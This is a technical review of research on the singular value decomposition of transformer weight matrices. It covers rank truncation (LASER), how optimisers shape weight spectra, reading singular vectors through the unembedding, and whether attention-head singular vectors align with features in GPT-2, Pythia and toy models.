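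| True or false claims (FEVER) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 24 | 1% |
| What one person knows about another's beliefs | 37.1% | 38.3% | 26 | 1% |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6% | 82.1% | 18 | 1% |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 14 | 1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.9% | 55.6% | 7 | 80% |

Keeping 1% of the rank leaves about 40 directions out of 4,096. Truncating several layers at once raised the CounterFact score further, to 29.2%. Llama 2 also improved, most on the task about beliefs, where its score rose from 44.8% to 63.4%. On CounterFact, truncating the MLP matrices of GPT-J's early layers made answers worse, and truncation began to help at around layer 20. Truncating attention matrices made little difference.

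Accuracy overstates some of these gains. On the gender task, truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy but also raised its loss on the correct word, from 3.86 to 4.20. The model ranked the correct word above the alternative more often, even though the correct word became less likely on average.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the model with only the tail of the matrix, on questions it had answered correctly only after truncation. It produced either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. Truncation mostly corrected answers about facts that appear rarely in the training data. They hypothesize that the tail stores competing answers, which conflict with the top directions and lead the model to produce a generic word.

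*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) applies the same truncation and finds the same shift. Given "Madrid is located in", the full model continues with "the" and the truncated one with "Spain". But "the" is also a good continuation in ordinary text, as in "the centre of the country". Preferring "the" therefore counts as an error on a test that accepts only "Spain", even though it lowers perplexity on ordinary text.

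For this reason the two sets of results don't conflict. Staats and colleagues deleted singular values from every matrix of a type at once and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues searched for the single deletion that most improved a narrow score, but it still slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity on text like its training data, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0. In both studies the tail held information that helps to predict text. The disagreement is over the word "noise", which fits the tail only relative to a particular task. *Small Singular Values Matter* reconciles the results differently, by suggesting that small values matter only in fine-tuned models, but the Pythia result makes that explanation unnecessary.

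LASER is also only weak evidence that the SVD picks out the right directions. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues set the smallest individual weights of GPT-J's matrices to zero, without using the SVD, and got a similar improvement on CounterFact. Removing a layer's matrix could also beat keeping it whole, although truncating it did better still. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening what certain late layers add, which can be done in several ways.

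The idea that small singular values are noise persists in work on compression. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to several matrices at once and describes the discarded values as less important or noisy. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) provides a better test by learning a mask that decides which singular values of Llama-2-7B to keep. At 80% of the original parameters, a mask that could keep any k values beat one restricted to the top k on every dataset, by 4% on open-domain questions. The top k directions give the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix, by the Eckart–Young theorem, but keeping them did not give the best performance. Across models, the learned masks left the MLP matrices largely uncompressed, which fits the finding that their small singular values carry information.

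### How the optimiser shapes the spectrum

The spectrum also depends on how a model was trained. AdamW and Muon, two optimisers in current use, produce different spectra. AdamW, long the standard choice, is Adam with a separate weight-decay step. Muon smooths the gradient matrix over recent steps. If the smoothed matrix has SVD USVᵀ, Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ, so all the singular values of the update are 1.

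Computing an SVD at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses an algebraic shortcut, which *Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) describes. For a matrix G = USVᵀ, the product GGᵀG equals US³Vᵀ. Matrix multiplication alone can therefore apply any polynomial with only odd powers to the singular values without changing the singular vectors. One simple choice is (3x − x³)/2, which, applied repeatedly, takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster polynomial of the same kind.

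Comparing spectra requires a measure of how concentrated they are. The effective rank divides the singular values by their sum, so that they act like probabilities pᵢ, and takes exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ). It equals the full rank when all the singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.75. (By this measure, LASER cut GPT-J's matrices far below their effective rank, so it removed more than a negligible remainder.)

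*Musec* (2026) confirms that Muon's updates have nearly full effective rank, but weights trained with such updates can still have a concentrated spectrum. To first order, an update Z changes a weight matrix's singular value σᵢ by uᵢᵀZvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors, and the rest of the update only rotates the singular vectors. The spectrum therefore becomes concentrated if updates keep adding to the pairs uᵢ and vᵢ that already have the largest singular values.

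Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, measured how the part of the update that changes the spectrum is distributed across singular directions in 12-layer language models trained on 0.8 billion tokens of web text. With AdamW, this part was largest in the leading directions and the effective rank of the weights fell heavily, whereas with Muon it was spread almost evenly over all directions and the effective rank was largely preserved. *Muon^p* tests an intermediate method, which replaces the gradient's singular values S with Sᵖ, for p between 0 and 1, so that the update keeps some of the gradient's spectrum. In training from scratch, this method reduced the effective rank much more sharply than Muon did.

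*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports similar results for a model with 124 million parameters. The entropy whose exponential is the effective rank averaged 0.38 higher with Muon than with AdamW across the attention matrices, which makes the effective rank about 1.5 times as high. By a different formula, (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², the effective rank of the attention input matrix was 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. These numbers come from a single run per optimiser, and both runs used the same learning rate, although the best rates for the two can differ widely.

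A random square matrix of the model's width, 768, would score about 550 by that second formula. So Muon's weights, though flatter than AdamW's, were still far more concentrated than a random matrix, and their top singular directions were still recognisable.

The contrast does not appear in every network. Beneventano and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with three runs per optimiser. AdamW did not reduce the rank of the weights there, and Muon again preserved it. AdamW also performed better than Muon on this task, although Muon had done better on language. The difference in spectra does occur in some networks outside language. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found that Muon's weights had a higher effective rank than Adam's in most layers of each of three architectures that classify 3D shapes.

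How far the top singular vectors stand out depends partly on the optimiser, whatever the model has learned. Goyal and Ramkumar tested an optimiser variant that equalises only the smaller singular values of each update. One version reached a held-out loss of 3.409, almost the same as AdamW's 3.396, and the variant kept the effective rank of Muon, which reached 3.280. Two models can thus predict text about equally well when one has a few dominant directions per matrix and the other spreads its gain over many, so neither kind of spectrum is what makes a model good.

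This matters for interpretability because most of the evidence on singular vectors comes from models such as Pythia and Llama, which were trained with variants of Adam. In a model trained with Muon, a fixed number of top directions would cover less of each matrix's total gain. The gaps between neighbouring singular values would also tend to be smaller relative to the values themselves, so a modest change to the weights could more easily mix the singular vectors. The closer the gains are to equal, the more a direction's contribution depends on the size of the inputs' components along it, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

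## Reading singular vectors as words

A singular value gives the strength of a direction but not its meaning. Researchers usually find a meaning by translating the singular vector into words, which also doesn't require running the model. This works for any singular vector in the residual stream, because the model already has a matrix that turns residual stream vectors into scores for words.

### From a direction to a list of words

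That matrix, the unembedding, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final state of the stream. To read a singular vector u, one multiplies the unembedding by u instead, which gives every token a score. The ten or twenty tokens with the highest scores are the reading of u. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, one also reads −u, whose top tokens are the ones with the lowest scores for u.

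Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the rows for "fire", "ice" and "the" are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, −1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives them scores of 1.4, −1.4 and 0.4, so it reads as "fire" and its negative reads as "ice".

The scores can also be read causally. If a layer adds a little of u to the stream and no later layer changes its output in response, the model's output scores change roughly in proportion to the list. That condition is unlikely to hold for an early layer.

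For an MLP's input matrix, only the right singular vectors lie in the residual stream, since the left ones are patterns over neurons. For its output matrix, only the left ones lie in the stream. Both sides of an OV matrix do, so one can read what a head responds to as well as what it writes. (Left and right are swapped in code that multiplies row vectors by matrices, so a paper's labels depend on which convention it uses.) *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this readout to investigate heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that support factual answers. The readout also works on the singular vectors of a weight difference.

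Because the scores are dot products, tokens with long rows tend to score higher. Molina (2023) found in *Traveling Words* that the longest token vectors in the smallest GPT-2 belong to rarely used tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and the shortest to words such as "at", "in" and "on". When the vectors are multiplied by the gains of the final normalisation layer, the shortest instead belong to punctuation such as the comma. Including the gains can therefore change the list of tokens that a singular vector produces.

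### What Millidge and Black found in GPT-2

Millidge and Black introduced this readout for singular vectors in 2022 and applied it to the OV matrices and both MLP matrices of GPT-2 models, mostly the 24-layer medium version. In one head of layer 22, the second singular vector decoded to words about writing, the third and fourth to words about recording, and the seventh to words about social media. Another head in that layer had separate vectors for frost, rain, killing and dogs, and one vector with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. Some heads gave only punctuation or nothing recognisable. QK matrices were much harder to read, which Millidge and Black thought was because they handle syntax rather than topics.

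They measured this by hand-labelling 40 directions in each of the 24 MLP input matrices, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed several themes. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. They report that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers are highly interpretable, but at layer 5, counting from the input, most were not.

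They then automated the labelling with GPT-3, using one prompt to ask for a theme and a second to ask whether that theme was right. A direction counted as interpretable only if both answers were positive. They ran this on the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable directions often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones.

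The two methods differ in which directions they rate as readable. In the hand labels, interpretability was low for the first vector, highest in the middle and low again towards the tail. In the GPT-3 labels, it stayed at about 70–80% for all 30 directions. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. They also acknowledge that GPT-3's labels tended to assign meaning where there was none, and that the second prompt only partly corrected this.

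Their baseline was a set of random Gaussian matrices, whose singular vectors produced no meaningful lists. This rules out the possibility that any direction looks meaningful, but it is the weakest kind of rotation control. They gave no GPT-3 score for the random matrices, so we can't tell how far the 70–80% is above the labeller's false-positive rate.

Millidge and Black noticed that a head often has one broad theme, such as law, and that its singular vectors cover lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. If everything a head writes is about law, then random rotations of its singular vectors will probably produce lists about law too. This makes a stricter control important, but they did not test whether the singular vectors separate the subtopics more cleanly than rotated ones do.

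*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the unembedding onto the whole subspace associated with a head, instead of choosing individual vectors, and finds the tokens that represent that subspace. Rotating the basis within the subspace leaves the projection unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on near-ties between singular values. The method also doesn't assign separate meanings to the directions inside the head.

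A singular vector's top tokens describe its direction only loosely. Millidge and Black wanted to search the model for directions that match a query such as "fire", so they converted words back into vectors and compared these with the singular vectors. Even when the query consisted of a singular vector's own top tokens, the cosine similarity with that vector was only about 0.5. They could not explain why it was so low. The conversion may be partly responsible, since it worked better with a pseudoinverse of the unembedding than with the ordinary embedding.

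### Late heads are easier to read

Molina repeated the exercise on the smallest GPT-2, reading both sides of every OV matrix in layers 0, 5 and 11. No head in layer 0 showed a pattern, and only one did in layer 5, with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last layer, nine of the twelve heads were readable. One paired terms from related jobs and industries, such as an input direction for "Dairy" with an output direction for "USDA", the US agriculture department. Others handled gendered words, place names or punctuation. These are one person's judgements, without a score or a random baseline, but they match the rise in readability with depth in the medium model.

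Early layers may work with directions that have no simple meaning. Alternatively, the readout may fail there because the residual stream is not yet in a form that the unembedding can decode. A reader asked Millidge and Black whether training a model to predict as early as possible would make the singular vectors more interpretable. They replied that it might, and that ordinary training puts no real pressure on the stream to match the output basis, although it seemed to match fairly well anyway.

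Manvi and Tajreen measured how well the readout matches a write direction's actual effect on the output scores in Gemma-2-2B. They added a small multiple of the direction to the stream and recorded how the scores changed at the last token of up to eight texts. They then compared these changes with the readout using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They took the directions from SVDs of matrix slices, but the test applies to any write direction.

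| Layers | MLP output directions | Attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early MLP layers, the word list gives almost no information about how the direction affects the output. In the middle layers it predicts the effect only moderately well, and the prediction doesn't improve steadily from layer to layer. In the last layer it predicts the effect well, because little computation remains. The figure there is lower for attention, possibly because its output still passes through one MLP. An early-layer vector may therefore have a meaning even if its word list is unreadable, and a vector with a readable list may still affect the output in ways the list doesn't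 predict.

### The singular vectors of the output matrix

The unembedding is also a weight matrix, and its SVD avoids the problem of mismatched layers. If the unembedding is UΣVᵀ, multiplying it by vᵢ gives σᵢuᵢ, so each left singular vector uᵢ is already a list of token scores. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, read the top 30 left singular vectors in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

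The words in a list often share a recognisable theme. One GPT-OSS list contains software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and another contains capitalised terms from formal specifications. One Gemma list contains adverbs such as "Ironically" and "needlessly". The list for Gemma's strongest direction, however, contains English words spelled with the old long s, such as "myſelf" and "Houſe".

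Miyashita scores each list by the average cosine between the unembedding rows of its top 20 tokens. The mean over 30 lists was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.39 for Gemma and 0.25 for Qwen. These scores are hard to interpret because Miyashita gives no baseline from random sets of tokens in the same model. That baseline may not be near zero, because token vectors usually share a common component. Molina found that subtracting the average token vector from GPT-2's token vectors changed their direction by an average cosine distance of 0.15, which implies a cosine of about 0.28 (1 − 0.85²) between the vectors of two random tokens.

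The score also doesn't track meaning. Gemma's adverbs scored 0.28, about the same as a list of plain numbers in GPT-OSS. Lists of Korean characters in Qwen scored above 0.6 because the tokens share a script. Gemma's old spellings scored highest, at 0.88, and they fill the lists of the first, fifth and sixth singular vectors. Those vectors are orthogonal, so a single cluster of words can spread over several singular directions.

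Miyashita takes the old spellings as a sign that Gemma's training data contained many digitised old books. The spellings could instead have been rare in the data, since tokens that rarely appear in training can end up with similar rows. Miyashita describes this in Qwen, where many apparently unused tokens have nearly identical scores on a measure of how strongly they contribute to the singular directions. Molina's finding that GPT-2's longest token vectors belong to rare tokens also fits this explanation. A prominent cluster in the output matrix could therefore reflect tokens that were either common or rare in training.

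The first singular vector can also change completely without changing the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding can have this effect, because it shifts all the scores equally and the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. In Qwen, the first singular value is almost six times the second, and some of that dominance may come from a component shared by all the rows, which has no effect on predictions.

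Several of Qwen's lists contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These lists appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned models, with similar scores, but the other two models had none. Miyashita concludes that the problem originates in pretraining, that later alignment does not remove it, and that developers should check base models this way before release.

The persistence is plausible, although nobody can check the lists because Miyashita withheld them. But it shows only that the words remain in the vocabulary with similar rows, and a model can have a row for a word without ever producing it. Gemma's output matrix was virtually identical before and after instruction tuning (scores differed by less than 0.003), so the tuning must have changed the model's behaviour through other weights. Fine-tuning could likewise stop Qwen from using the offensive words without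 altering their rows. Testing that requires generating text from both versions, which the study did not do.

Miyashita also uses the SVD to look for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically. The method sums the absolute values of a token's contributions to all singular directions, weighted by the singular values, and flags tokens with low totals. In GPT-OSS it flagged 9,819 tokens, including one already known to be a glitch. But the total differs from the ordinary length of the token's row only in using absolute values instead of squares, and that length can be computed without an SVD. Finding one known glitch token is therefore weak evidence that the singular directions matter.

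### Labelling a direction from the text that activates it

A direction can also be labelled without the unembedding, by finding text on which the residual stream has a large component along that direction. This requires data and running the model, but it doesn't assume that the layer shares the output's basis. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. That makes 12,288 directions, counting both signs of each vector and both sides of the QK and OV matrices in all 512 heads.

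Cho and colleagues scanned five million tokens of text and gave a language model the 16 passages that activated each direction most strongly. The model wrote a description of the direction, then used it to pick out 8 activating passages among 20 random ones. They scored its choices by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the activating passages and wrongly picks few others. Random guessing scores 0.143. The examples they show score between 0.67 and 1.00, but many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that those directions may have abstract functions that can't be described by the literal content of a passage.

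In layer 11, the second pair of QK singular vectors in one head was labelled "words related to celebrating cultural or religious festivals" and "months holidays and seasonal events". The labels scored 0.96 and 1.00. On a text about Halloween, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the pair's singular value to zero. Other vectors in the same head handled places of origin, so a single label for the whole head would have left out part of what it does.

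Cho and colleagues reject the inference from high scores to meaningful directions, because earlier work found that automated labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random features. The scores should therefore be compared with those of a good labeller on random directions, rather than with 0.143, the score of a labeller who guesses. Cho and colleagues instead argue that the singular vectors are intrinsically significant directions of the weights, which assumes what they need to show, and that ablation changes attention. The ablation results are real evidence, but they come from selected examples and are not compared with the effect of removing a rotated direction of equal strength.

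Cho and colleagues also tested whether the top pair of QK vectors characterises a head as a whole. For every pair of heads, they compared the distance between the heads' top rank-one pieces with the similarity of their attention patterns on 256 texts. Heads with closer pieces attended more similarly, but the correlation was slight, though statistically significant, as expected with about 131,000 pairs. They suggest that the correlation is slight because the input spaces of different layers may be poorly aligned. It could also be slight because much of what a head does depends on its other singular vectors.

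### Does the model use the readable directions?

Readable axes can come from word statistics alone. Latent semantic analysis, an old method for searching documents, makes a table of how often each word occurs in each document, reduces the weight of common words, and takes the SVD. The resulting axes are often interpretable, sometimes with opposite meanings at the two ends, although nothing in the table processes language. A commenter on Millidge and Black's post raised this example and suggested that either readable axes are poor evidence of semantic processing, or much of what people call semantic processing consists of simple associations between words. Millidge and Black had described the loose themes in early layers as "association clusters".

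Both lessons are compatible with the model using these directions. But the unembedding already places related words near each other, so a direction close to one animal word will tend to have others in its list. Much of a list's coherence therefore comes from the unembedding rather than the matrix under study, which makes a coherent list less informative than it looks.

The top singular direction, which has the largest gain, is not necessarily the most meaningful. In the attention heads that Millidge and Black studied, it nearly always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. The top direction of GPT-OSS's output matrix lists punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". Davis Brown reported in a comment that image networks behave similarly. In a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs, the top direction tended to encode a fur or hair texture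 common to many classes. Directions with a large gain seem to encode something that many inputs share, which may be useful for prediction but makes them poorly suited to controlling any one concept.

Molina's measurements at the last layer of GPT-2 support the same conclusion. When common nouns such as "time" and "life" passed through the OV matrices, a few heads preserved the noun's meaning, but the largest vectors usually came from heads that promoted common tokens such as "the" and the comma.

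Millidge and Black tested directly whether the model uses these directions by deleting them. Deleting a direction means subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the matrix, which needs no training. They deleted the "fire" vector from a head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium and tested the model on a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" dropped much more than when they deleted other vectors from the same head. Deleting the "ice" vector made "fire" more likely.

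This shows that the direction was active on that prompt and that the model's output partly depended on it. But layer 22 is the second-to-last layer, where the readout already predicts the effect on the output fairly well, so removing a vector that raises the score of "fire" will naturally lower that score. A more demanding test would check whether the model also loses the ability to answer questions about fire while keeping its other abilities.

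Deleting a singular vector from one head or MLP also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. In the comments, Millidge and Black said they thought this was due to redundancy. Many layers and heads do similar processing, they suggested, so the others continue when one loses its "fire" direction. They concluded that reliable edits would need many coordinated deletions, but they had not yet developed a way to choose them. When one reader asked about deleting all the unreadable directions, or all the readable ones, they said they had not tried it and suspected that either would do too much damage to be informative. Another reader proposed removing every "fire" direction from the direct path to the output and measuring accuracy on sentences that end in "fire". Millidge and Black called this a good idea and said they would work along those lines.

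*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reads the singular vectors of MLP matrices as words and also estimates how much each singular direction contributes directly to a prediction, using Xue and Andrzejak's subspace contribution analysis. They report that in the GPT-2 family this method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate network. The speed is an advantage, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are better units than other directions.

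Ahmad and colleagues instead learned masks that select the directions a model uses for a task, regardless of whether those directions are readable. Besides the pronoun task, they learned masks for two others, in which the model must name the right person in a sentence or produce a number larger than a given one. Comparing the word lists of the directions a mask keeps with those of the directions it discards would test whether readability predicts use.

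## When the singular vectors of attention heads match features

A list of words cannot show whether a model uses a direction. Attention heads allow a more direct test, because a QK matrix only scores pairs of tokens. If its singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for the score of any given pair, and removing those few should change where the head attends. The best evidence that singular vectors match features comes from such tests.

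### Channels between heads

Much of this work relies on a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier research identified the heads responsible in the smallest GPT-2. "Mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and "inhibition" heads stop them from attending to the repeated name. Heads are labelled by layer and then number, so head 9.9, a mover head, is in layer 9.

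Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how the inhibition heads pass their signal to head 9.9. They started from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues (2021), which is the Frobenius norm of the product of the matrix with which one head writes and the matrix with which a later head reads, divided by the norms of the two matrices. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. For whole matrices, the score was mostly noise, and heads known to work together scored no higher than others.

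They then split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces and scored each piece. A piece's singular value cancels out of this score, so the score measures only how strongly the later head reads the piece's write direction. In head 8.6, the piece with the third-largest singular value scored five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece, which ranked seventh by singular value in head 7.9 and second in head 8.10.

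The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting a dominant piece from one head usually reduced this score by 7–14%, although head 7.3 was an exception. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the dominant piece of each inhibition head, the average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, and when they kept only the piece with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. The singular vectors were useful here, but the size of the singular values did not reliably show which vectors mattered.

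The dominant pieces encode a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its dominant piece's write direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head's attention shifted away from the first or the second name, regardless of which was correct. Unrelated pieces and random heads had no such effect.

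To check that this affects the model's answer as well as its attention, Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signal between prompts that differed only slightly. The swap removed 97.5% of the gap between the scores of the two names and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A single direction that other researchers had trained for this purpose removed 111.5% of the gap and changed 45.1% of answers. The directions found from the weights alone were therefore nearly as effective as the trained one, although Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads to examine.

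The same channel also matters in a task where the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Setting the dominant pieces of three inhibition heads to chosen values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scored with four. Merullo and colleagues chose the values according to the position of the correct answer, so the result shows that these directions can point the model to an item in a list, but someone still has to specify which item.

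However, the link between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before, had no dominant piece. In Pythia-160M, the one inhibition head found did have a dominant piece.

### A toy model with visible features

These results do not explain why a head's singular vectors would match features. Franco and colleagues studied this question by adding an attention head to the toy compression network of Elhage and colleagues. The resulting network was small enough for them to see both the features and the singular vectors.

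The network's input is a list f of feature strengths. Each feature is present with probability p and, if present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network maps f to a token vector Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions, and then approximates f as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). The reconstruction loss is the squared error.

The head gives a query token r and a key token s the score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the head's QK matrix, and a softmax turns the scores of several key tokens into attention weights. Franco and colleagues specify which pairs of features should raise the score, and by how much, then compute the resulting attention weights. The attention loss L_attn is the cross-entropy between these target weights and the head's actual weights. Training adjusts the features and Ω together to minimise L_recon + λL_attn.

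Without the attention loss, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After this training, Ω had one large singular value, whose left singular vector matched the first feature and whose right singular vector matched the second. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to attend to, all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors. The pairs with the highest target scores got the largest singular values.

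The match held when the loss weight λ varied over two orders of magnitude, and when the number of features, the head size and the random seed changed. It failed when each feature was present in less than about 4% of tokens, because the relevant pairs then occurred too rarely for the network to learn them. By default, each feature was present in about half of all tokens. Many features of language are far rarer, although language models train on far more data.

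### The whitening theorem

When the head should attend to only one pair of features, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, a theorem by Franco and colleagues gives the trained matrix exactly. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can occur in a query token, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ. (This Σ is unrelated to the matrix of singular values.) Define Y and Σ_Y in the same way for key tokens. The trained matrix is

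Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive constant α. It has rank one, so it has only one pair of singular vectors with a nonzero singular value, and they point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ "whitens" a feature, which means that it shrinks the feature's components along directions that the features as a whole use heavily.

Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then Σ_X has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). For the feature (1, 0), the singular vector points along (2, −1). Its cosine with the feature is 2/√5, or 0.89, which is an angle of about 27°. (If we first scale (1, 1) to length one, as the theorem's setting assumes, the singular vector points along (3, −1) and the cosine is 0.95.)

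The tilt makes the singular vector a better detector. A detector along (1, 0) reads 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its output doesn't distinguish them. The whitened detector (2/3, −1/3) reads 2/3 for (1, 0), 1/3 for (1, 1) and −1/3 for (0, 1). Its response to (1, 0) is weaker, but it now differs from its response to (1, 1).

The tilt is a problem for steering, though, because adding (2, −1) to a token changes two features instead of one. It adds the feature (1, 0) twice and subtracts (0, 1) once. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X undoes the whitening and recovers the feature's direction, turning (2, −1) into (3, 0). In a real model, both the features and Σ_X are unknown. Under the theorem's assumptions, Σ_X is proportional to the covariance of the token vectors, which one could measure, but those assumptions include that features occur independently and equally often.

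The cross-entropy is lowest only when the head's attention equals the target attention on every input. Two sets of scores give the same softmax only if they differ by a constant, so the head must reproduce all the differences between the target scores. Because tokens vary in every direction, only the matrix that produced the target can do this.

The whitening in the theorem comes from the definition of the target. Ideally, the score would be 1 when both features are present and 0 for every other pair of features, but with more features than dimensions, generally no matrix achieves this. The proof replaces this ideal target with the whitened matrix, which is the closest fit in squared error. This is a sensible choice, but the theorem does not prove that a head trained on the ideal target would learn the same matrix. The evidence for that comes from the toy experiments.

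### Why the features become orthogonal

Matching several features is harder because singular vectors are orthogonal and features may not be. In the toy network, the features the head uses become orthogonal during training, both to each other and to the features it ignores. In a run with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attended pair, the other 18 features moved into the eight dimensions that the pair did not occupy.

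Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which rises when features overlap. Making the attended features orthogonal reduces the overlap, and it need not increase the attention loss, because the singular vectors can rotate with the features. Another of their theorems covers a simple case with two pairs of features, where the first pair already matches the singular vectors. If the second key feature can be made orthogonal to the first without increasing the attention loss, then the two are orthogonal in every optimal arrangement.

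A run with four attended pairs shows the process. The first left singular vector aligned with its feature by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The second singular vector kept turning until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly into alignment with it. The remaining pairs aligned afterwards, in order of their target scores.

The toy network has only one head. In a language model, many heads read from the same residual stream, and two heads may need different sets of features to be orthogonal. Franco and colleagues leave open how alignment would work in that case.

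### Uneven and crowded features

When features are spread evenly, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix, so whitening doesn't change any directions and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Franco and colleagues also prove that the match is close when the spread is nearly even. They write Σ_X as (N/D)(I + E), where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions, and measure unevenness by the spectral norm of E. If the query and key features are equally uneven, their bound limits the angle between a singular vector and its feature only when this norm is below about 0.11.

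Real features seem to be far more uneven. Franco and colleagues used the 24,576 dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for GPT-2's features and measured norms between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to GPT-2.

They tested this range in the toy model instead. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them by up to about seven times along a random direction, and trained only the head. Even near the highest norm in GPT-2, the average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. Undoing the whitening improved the match considerably, which supports the theorem's formula. But 0.75 is a weaker result than it looks, because chance matches are close in so few dimensions. The best match between a random direction and ten orthogonal ones has an average cosine of about 0.61.

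A head may also need to respond to more pairs of features than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave heads with 5 or 10 dimensions up to twice that many pairs. Most singular vectors still matched one feature each, and the pairs with the lowest target scores all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. The head can't distinguish features that share a singular vector, so it may attend to a mismatched pair. Real heads, which often have 64 or 128 dimensions, might have to respond to far more pairs per dimension, since models store features in superposition.

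Adding rotary position embedding to the toy model disrupted the match less. The singular vectors of the distance-zero QK matrix still matched the features, including one pair whose target score depended on the distance between the tokens.

### Sparse attention decomposition

In a real model nobody has the list of features to compare with, so researchers have to test something that alignment predicts. The SVD splits the score of a token pair into one term per singular direction:

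rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

If the singular vectors match features and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that the head uses, then only a few of these terms should be large. Franco and Crovella (2024) introduced this idea, called sparse attention decomposition, in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They used it to find which earlier heads influence a mover head, 9.9. They first looked for heads whose output resembled the token that 9.9 receives, but many heads scored highly and the known links were not evident. When they counted only output along the singular vectors responsible for the attention, the known inhibition head 8.6 stood out, and two others, 7.3 and 7.9, were also visible.

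Attention depends on how a token's score compares with the scores of the other tokens. Franco and colleagues therefore subtract the other tokens' average score from the token's score, call the difference relative attention, and split it into terms. They measure sparsity as the square of the terms' average size divided by the average of their squares. This ratio is 1 when all n terms are the same size and 1/n when only one is nonzero.

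The Pythia-160M test used one IOI prompt, 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task, and checkpoints from throughout training. The terms became sparser as training went on, much as they had in the toy model. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. The number was also small for most GPT-2 heads across 128 prompts. The terms were much less sparse in some Pythia heads, possibly because those heads respond to more features at once.

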